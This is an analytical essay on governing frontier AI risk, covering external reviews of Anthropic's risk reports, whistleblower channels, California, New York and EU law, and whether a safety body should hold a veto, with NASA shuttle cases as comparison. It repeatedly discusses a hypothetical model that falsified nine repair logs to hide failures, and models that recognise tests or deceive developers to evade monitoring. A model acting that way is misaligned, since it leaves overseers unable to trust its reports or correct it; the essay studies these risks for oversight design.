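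The timing of a warning affects what a developer can do about it. OpenAI's testers examined an update that was nearly ready for launch, when the obvious choices were to release it or hold it back. The clearest evidence of sycophancy came only after the public had the model. Apollo warned Anthropic early enough for it to retrain Opus 4, but by launch Apollo's findings applied to a version Anthropic no longer planned to sell. Anthropic could have kept the advantage of early testing by agreeing with Apollo in advance on a second round of tests and on the results that would satisfy Apollo's objection.

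## Outside reviewers, employees and the law as checks on the decision

Apollo Research could advise Anthropic not to deploy Claude Opus 4 but could not prevent deployment. Most outside checks on frontier developers have the same limit. Reviewers and employees can expose a bad decision, and California's AI safety law mainly makes companies disclose more. But the European Commission can require a company to take a model off the EU market. Dario Amodei wants the US government to be able to block risky training, but Congress has not passed such a law.

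### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In October 2026 three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

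A judgement that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited can quickly become out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious misalignment nobody has found, and a 1% chance that such a model would succeed if it tried to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 3%, although the evidence about alignment has not changed. Anthropic's report lists the related limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

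Anthropic makes four arguments against undiscovered misalignment. Two, based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, each support the conclusion that severe and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with adversarially designed training and on an analysis of how the company actually trained its models, support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines the four to conclude "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but these may not be, because a tendency to hide misconduct from evaluators could have distorted both the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

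The METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that were in the internal version but not the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But if an Anthropic model had produced the nine falsified logs and the company's staff had left them out of the internal report, METR would not have known about them.

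Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions, though the comments led to minor changes in wording and some improvements in method. Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the criticism. But five days before the review came out, it announced that it had begun giving METR much greater access, which should reduce reliance on a report that the company wrote.

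### What reviewers may see and publish

Outsiders can find problems even in a written report. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to them. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

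A small sample can miss a minority view entirely. If 14% of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). One miscounted answer also changes the result more in a sample of 20 than in one of 2,000.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence outside the original report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. Anthropic had released the model months before METR published its review in May, so the review came too late to affect the original decision, though it could improve later reports.

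METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more private information. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

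That right to disclose redactions meant Anthropic could not quietly remove an awkward finding, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and so wants reviewers to act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outside experts could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

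Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, which they do mainly through public documents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because a detailed account of how AI agents run experiments could help a rival both monitor its own agents and build better ones. A reviewer could publish the results of monitoring tests without the research methods, though the two will not always be easy to separate.

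### When Anthropic has to invite outsiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an external review when a Risk Report covers sufficiently capable models and the company has significantly redacted it. The reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. When Anthropic introduced this requirement in February 2026, it said the requirement did not yet apply to its models, so METR's early work was voluntary. The company's finding in November about the pace of its research may mean that reviews are required more often.

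None of these reviews suspends a release or internal use. A negative verdict would give the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to reconsider, and the trustees could raise it with the directors they elect.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed closer supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

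Evaluators inside the company could do more about the nine falsified logs than readers of a finished report could. They could look at the original records, ask for new runs and find out whether a scoring rule had rewarded clean logs. They might also learn of the problem while training was still under way, when the company could fix it most easily.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access and promised that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models, own no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. Anthropic and other companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

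*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and a ban on owning shares would not solve the problem these ties create.

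Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The evaluators' main protection is publicity. If Anthropic ended their access just after they had asked about nine falsified logs, they could say so publicly, which would embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually careful. That threat might persuade Anthropic to delay a launch, but the company would still make the decision.

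### Employees who want to object

Employees often know about a problem before any reviewer does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have internal channels for reporting concerns, but Google has said less than the other two about how its channels apply to AI safety.

| Company | Reporting channel | Promise about retaliation | Limits on non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer; a board member if the complaint is about that officer | Policy protects people who report | Such terms may not stop anyone raising safety concerns or disclosing that the terms exist |
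| OpenAI | *Raising Concerns Policy*, with an anonymous hotline | Policy prohibits retaliation | Dropped the terms from its standard exit agreements in 2024 and released most former staff |
| Google | Managers, human resources and a company-wide helpline | Code of conduct prohibits retaliation | No published limit specific to AI safety |

A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise an employer. Anthropic made its commitment about such terms in version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024. OpenAI changed its practice after news reports in May 2024 that it had asked departing employees to accept lifelong terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. Few employees would criticise a safety decision if doing so might cost them most of their savings.

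Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation through the *Raising Concerns Policy* and promises to investigate. The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni has made this process less reassuring, because a policy against retaliation helps only if employees can tell which conduct it protects.

Google designed its reporting channels for the full range of problems at a large company, from harassment to bribery. An evaluator could use the helpline to report the nine logs, but whoever received the report might not understand it or know who could delay the model. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects some disclosures and voids contract terms that would prevent them.

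California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some of these promises legal force. It prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least every quarter.

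The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluators who found the nine logs would probably qualify, but a salesperson who heard about them would not. The evaluators would also need reasonable cause to believe either that the company had broken the law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Nine falsified logs might not be enough to show such a danger, but they could support a belief that the company had broken the law if it had published a false statement about how it handled such findings. The act does not expressly protect an employee who takes the logs to a journalist.

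The duty to inform directors is useful because, at most of these companies, a finding can otherwise go no further than an executive. But a quarterly summary could reach the board two months after a release, so an employee who wants to stop an imminent launch still has to persuade someone with the authority to do so.

### What the laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, how they manage the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, and how internal governance ensures that they do both. The law does not require a company to name the person who decides.

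Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident, which directly concerns misalignment, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

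The repair test in the hypothetical case was not designed to provoke deception, so the nine falsified logs might meet the first parts of this definition. But the company could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report them, because a model that failed at ordinary repairs and hid the failures clumsily had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That argument would be much harder to make if a model that ran the company's security systems had done the same.

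SB 53 does not expressly give any state official the power to stop a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a flagship product. The law works mainly by making a company's own commitments enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less.

Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy, has accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance document alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the complaint, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin also says that this document contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to avoid fixing every test in a legal document, but it is a weaker reason to have no firm rule on internal use, where Anthropic itself expects the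 risk of sabotage to arise first.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, outsiders will learn little from the framework if the state accepts a company's assurance that it assigned the tiers in private. By demanding the records, officials could find out whether anyone made the assessment before the release.

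New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, so the final law is mostly about disclosure.

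A company that signs the EU's *Code of Practice* promises to proceed with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, and to give the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining that judgement. It must usually also involve independent external evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act, the law behind the Code.

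Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Signatories also promise to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

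Also in August, the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have required a developer to withdraw a frontier model so far.

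| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Can an official stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No express power |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, on the EU market |

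The European Commission's power under Article 93 applies most clearly to release. If a company trained the log-editing model in California and used it only to write its own code, the model would not be on the EU market, and the Commission would have difficulty halting the training. The California attorney general's agreement with OpenAI is unusual because it strengthens a committee's power to halt releases, but it binds only OpenAI.

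### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic's proposals have become more demanding during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The law would override state law only on the specific safety matters it covered. That month, a House Democrat and a House Republican released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

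In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, TNW reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court test puts the burden of proof on the government. In the earlier worked example, the nine falsified logs raised the probability of dangerous misalignment to about 1%, which was enough for the head of safety to halt the release. A government lawyer could hardly persuade a judge that a 1% chance of misalignment was an imminent catastrophe. The evidence would probably become strong enough only after the model had caused serious damage or come very close to it.

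Without a court's involvement, officials could block a model because they disliked the company's politics, or delay it at a rival's request. A judge could require them to produce evidence without requiring them to show that harm was imminent. The law might, for example, let officials impose a short halt when a company could not explain a troubling result, and require them to justify any extension to a judge.

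Calvin objected that the bill set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a company's systems, and that some of its language seemed meant to stop states from blocking them. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some respects than the Frontier Act, the main bill already before Congress. But he thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

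Amodei went further on 30 November in a second essay on pacing, which outlines five measures: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The government would gain the power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

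The waiting period could matter a great deal for misalignment evidence, because it would bar a powerful new model from its most consequential internal work until evaluators had had time to examine it. They could repeat the repair test with different rewards and trace the cause of the falsified logs before the model helped to train a successor. However, a model that behaved well for 90 days because it recognised the tests would still pass.

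Congress would also have to decide who could use the blocking power and how much evidence they would need. If officials had to rely on the company's account of the nine logs, they would be in the same position as a poorly informed board. Embedded evaluators could solve that problem if the law let them report directly to the government and barred the company from removing them. The law guarantees neither protection under Anthropic's present voluntary arrangement.

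Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and slower frontier development might preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related concern about the September plan, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. But Karpf worries that the industry will be allowed to police itself, which is a reason for stronger outside control.

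Sacks's charge fits the leaked bill better than the November plan. The bill would protect Anthropic from regulators by making models hard to block and limiting state law. The plan would expose Anthropic to regulators by giving the government power to stop training, and its rule about much stronger models would affect the leading companies first. The plan could still favour large companies if its detailed requirements also applied to small developers whose models posed little danger.

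Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals, but Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his ideas had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could advance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump could veto a bill that let officials block a model, and overriding him would require a two-thirds majority in each house.

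## Arguments for and against giving a safety body a veto

Without a new law, a company could give its own safety body a veto, so that a release, a training run or internal use stops whenever the body refuses to approve it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may already have something like this power, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. Neither company has given a veto to the evaluators and safety researchers who know the evidence best.

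The case for a veto runs as follows:

1. People who gain from a release tend to discount evidence against it.
2. A separate body that gains nothing from the release would judge that evidence better.
3. If the people who gain can reject the body's advice, they will sometimes reject it wrongly.
4. The body should therefore be able to stop the work.

A safety body with a veto will sometimes stop work that was safe, so supporters of the veto must also show that these mistakes would do less harm than the ones it prevents. Much of the best evidence comes from NASA's space shuttle program, because public inquiries into its two disasters recorded who had doubts beforehand and who could have acted on them.

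### The night before Challenger's launch

Incentives alone make the first premise plausible. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. They also have a strong reason to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, because a pause is extremely costly. But companies can also lose money from a bad release. Schuett cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, worth $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The risk of such losses should make managers careful about faults that customers will notice at once, but it is a weaker deterrent against releasing a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage.

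On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rings would seal too slowly. The lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and forecasters expected the air to be about 26°F at launch. The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Hot gas had leaked past the rings on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger.

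NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, and one of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had acted at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

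Lund gave a slightly different explanation. He testified that Thiokol had always had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff felt they had to prove the boosters would fail, and they could not. So the managers may have gone wrong partly because the burden of proof had shifted. The case may also make managers look worse than they usually are, because nobody holds an inquiry when managers overrule worried engineers and the flight goes well.

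Challenger is also an awkward example for supporters of a veto, because Thiokol came close to having one. Hardy had said that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's objection therefore put the launch in doubt, and Thiokol came under pressure to withdraw it. Nobody told the officials at the top about the engineers' advice, and the launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

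### Managing risk, challenging decisions and auditing the process

The second premise depends on what the separate body does and how it gets its information. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a scheme common in banking and other industries. The first line is the people who develop and sell the product, and they manage its risks. The second line, usually the risk, legal and compliance teams, supports them and challenges their decisions. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

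If the nine falsified logs appeared at a company organised like this, the engineers training the model would look for the cause and try to fix it. The risk team would question their explanation, perhaps by asking for the same test under a different scoring rule. An internal auditor would check whether the risk team had seen the full records and whether the company had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would then tell the directors how far they could trust the reports they received.

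In this scheme the auditors give the board the information it needs to intervene, but do not stop work themselves. If they held a veto, they would have to audit their own use of it. It would therefore be better to give the veto to the second line, although this would change the second line's role too. Schuett counts a legal team as second-line only if it has no power to decide. A risk team with a veto would share responsibility for what the company released, and the auditors would need to check its refusals and approvals as well as the engineers' work.

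In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% of those familiar with the three lines of defence said their organisation followed the scheme, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics object that second-line staff are often too close to the people seeking profit, lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks some ineffective practices will go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.

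Rocket launches provide somewhat better evidence. The Aerospace Corporation, which has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, independently checks US Air Force launches from the design stage on. It is under no pressure over cost or schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks and 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may not explain the whole gap, since the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch. But the gap is large, and is what one would expect if a separate body with enough expertise judged the evidence better.

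Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies seemed to have internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. In 2023, Schuett found that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an audit function of this kind. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors should cover, what technical information they need, whether to hire them from outside, and how often they should report. It argues that such a function would help companies meet their commitments under the EU's *Code of Practice*.

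### What NASA changed, and how it worked

After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it that authority, and much of the agency's safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, NASA's once strong safety programme had come to exist in name only.

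In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without them. Safety staff belonged to the teams handling the problem but were largely silent. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent safety function with the power to stop launch preparations and to intervene during a flight. A veto over launches could not have helped once Columbia was in orbit. Similarly, a veto that covers only a model's release would not let a safety body stop the developer from using the model internally.

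The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in Warwick's news report. Only the authority could waive its standards. Before Challenger, one project manager had restricted launches because of O-ring damage and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, without the most senior launch officials knowing.

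NASA introduced an Independent Technical Authority and set up an engineering and safety centre to carry out independent tests and reviews. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues later analysed the authority's own risks in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*.

The new arrangements faced a public test in June 2006, before a flight by the shuttle Discovery. Of the roughly 20 senior officials who voted on whether to launch, only the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted no (Kestenbaum, 2006). They were worried about foam around brackets on the fuel tank, a risk NASA had formally rated "probable/catastrophic". A propulsion group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

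NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, cleared the launch anyway. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that both dissenters wrote on the flight certificate that they opposed launching but did not object to Griffin's decision. They thought the foam endangered the shuttle more than its crew, who could shelter in the space station and wait for rescue. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

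Discovery's safe return does little to show who was right. The rating meant a catastrophe was probable over about 100 flights. If "probable" means a 50% chance, the risk on a single flight was about 0.7% (1 − 0.5^(1/100)), so Discovery would almost certainly have come back even if the rating was correct. Over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned, the risk would have been about 11% if nobody had fixed the brackets.

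NASA had given its safety officials more independence, but not a veto. Unlike in 1986, the objections reached the person in charge, who had to reject them openly. A veto might have kept Discovery on the ground, but it might also have changed the votes. O'Connor voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level, and he was content for Griffin to accept the risk. Officials may be slower to object when their objection is final, so a company that replaces advice with a veto could hear fewer objections, especially about findings as ambiguous as the nine logs.

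### How often may the veto-holder be wrong?

A veto changes the outcome only when the safety body wants to stop and the decision-maker wants to go ahead. Let *q* be the share of those disagreements in which the model really is dangerous. As in the earlier worked example, *C* is the cost of a delay and *H* is the harm from going ahead with a dangerous model. If a halt prevents all of that harm, the veto is worth having when:

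*q* > *C* / *H*

The head of product in that example put the cost of delay at 20 and the harm at 1,000. Even on his figures, the body's halts would break even if only one in 50 were right, because 50 halts would cost 1,000 in total, the same as the disaster they prevented. On the head of safety's figures, one in 200 would be enough.

However, a body that was wrong 49 times out of 50 would struggle to keep anyone's confidence. There is a 55% chance that its first 30 halts would all be false alarms (0.98³⁰), in which case staff would see 30 delayed launches and no danger averted. Even a justified halt might look like a false alarm, because the company would probably retrain the model and nobody would find out what the original would have done. Executives could then demand an end to the veto, with the support of staff whose work it had delayed.

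The body could make halts less disruptive by stopping only the risky use of a model, such as letting it run security systems, and allowing other work to continue. It could also state in advance which result would end the halt. In the case of the nine logs, it might ask for 5,000 more runs under a corrected scoring rule and lift the halt if the falsification disappeared. A two-week delay with a clear end would be easier to defend than an open-ended one based on general unease.

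Thiokol's engineers had a general worry and few figures when they opposed launching Challenger, and they were right. A safety body that had to meet a strict standard of evidence before using its veto might have to let a similar launch go ahead.

### Protecting the veto-holder and the evaluators

A chief executive who can dismiss the veto-holder can avoid a veto by appointing someone more agreeable. Anthropic's policy sets no term for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the chief executive for reappointment each year. A fixed term would give the holder more security. The director of Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, serves for at least eight years. The Columbia investigators praised this long term mainly because it retains knowledge, but it also lets a director outlast several superiors who object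 to the director's decisions.

A fixed term also protects a holder who turns out to be incompetent, or too friendly with management. The company could deal with this by letting only the board dismiss the holder, and only for stated reasons. But job security is not enough if someone else controls the budget. NASA's programmes "bought" their safety services, so the experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they were checking. At an AI company, the safety body would need its own staff and computing power. Otherwise the research division could delay the 5,000 extra runs by having no processors to spare.

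If the veto-holder's position is secure, an executive who wants a release may pressure the evaluators instead, as NASA's managers pressured Thiokol before the Challenger launch. If an evaluator agrees to attribute evidence of misalignment to a software fault, the veto-holder no longer has a reason to stop work. Information can also get lost without any pressure. During Columbia's flight, a 40-minute briefing on the possible damage had become a three-minute item by the time it reached the managers running the mission.

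Direct access to the board is a partial remedy. Evaluators who disagreed with the official account of the logs could send the directors their own account and the original records. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such complaints, because they do not answer to management and can go to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company. But Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

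The evaluators might still say nothing if they feared for their careers. Naval Reactors tries to prevent this by requiring its managers to examine a proposal critically themselves when nobody dissents. An AI company could copy this practice without giving anyone a veto.

### A veto that only the board can lift

Some people would object to a veto even if its holder were independent and well informed. A safety body is blamed for disasters but rarely for delays, so it has a reason to stop work too often. Someone responsible for both safety and progress must also consider the harm a delay would do. *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* quotes Griffin on the shuttle's foam: "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation." He also had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. He accepted that another major accident could end the programme, and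 he took public responsibility for that risk.

Griffin's case shows what an accountable decision-maker can do well. He attended the review, heard the objections and explained why he disagreed. But any appeal by the dissenters would have gone to him, and he had already made up his mind. Accountability also does little for the people harmed by a disaster, since replacing a chief executive would not undo a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model.

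A company could meet part of this objection by giving the safety body a veto that only a recorded board vote can overturn. If the safety body refused approval because of the nine logs, work would stop. The chief executive could ask the board to overrule the refusal, and the safety body would present its evidence to the directors directly. Each director's vote and reasons would go into the minutes. The directors, who are responsible for the whole company, would make the final decision and could quickly let work resume after an obvious false alarm.

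This kind of veto would also change what happens when the board knows little. An uninformed board would normally let the release go ahead, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Under the veto, the release would wait until the directors had heard both sides and were willing to put their names to a decision. They might still defer to the chief executive, but they would have to do so explicitly.

The value of the vote depends on how independent the board is. Meta's directors would be unlikely to uphold a veto that Mark Zuckerberg opposed, because he controls who sits on the board. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be a better body to hold the vote than the company's board, where Sam Altman has a vote. Anthropic's board would be a stronger check than Meta's because a trust elects most of its directors.

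On balance, the case is stronger for a veto that the board can lift than for an absolute one. An absolute veto makes sense only if the safety body's judgement is much better than everyone else's, and there is no good evidence of that yet. A veto that the board can lift makes sense as long as the body is right often enough to justify a delay and a second look.

### Where the comparison with NASA fails

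The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best evidence that a strong veto can last. It began after the loss of the USS *Thresher* in 1963. Managers who build submarines cannot relax a safety requirement without approval from both the technical authority and a separate organisation that checks compliance. But SUBSAFE's requirements are clear and achievable, so everyone can tell when a manager is asking for an exception. AI developers have no comparable standard for misalignment. A safety body that vetoed a release because of falsified logs, for example, would be relying on its own judgement, which is easier to dispute than a written rule.

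Engineers testing a shuttle part also didn't have to worry that it would behave differently because it was being tested. Thiokol, for example, had cut pieces out of O-rings to see how much damage they could take and still form a seal. An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so the safety body could approve a dangerous model in good faith. A veto can't correct that error, and might make it worse if other staff stopped looking for problems because the body had approved the model.

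O'Connor and Scolese could accept Griffin's decision because the astronauts had somewhere to shelter. The public would have nowhere to shelter from a model that escaped human control, which strengthens the case for a veto. Competition weakens the case, because a careless rival may go ahead while an AI company halts its work. NASA faced deadlines and a limited budget, but no rival was about to launch a less safe shuttle if Discovery stayed on the ground.

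Training and internal use also have no equivalent of a launch date. A veto over either would have little effect unless the company set fixed points at which work stopped until the safety body approved continuing.
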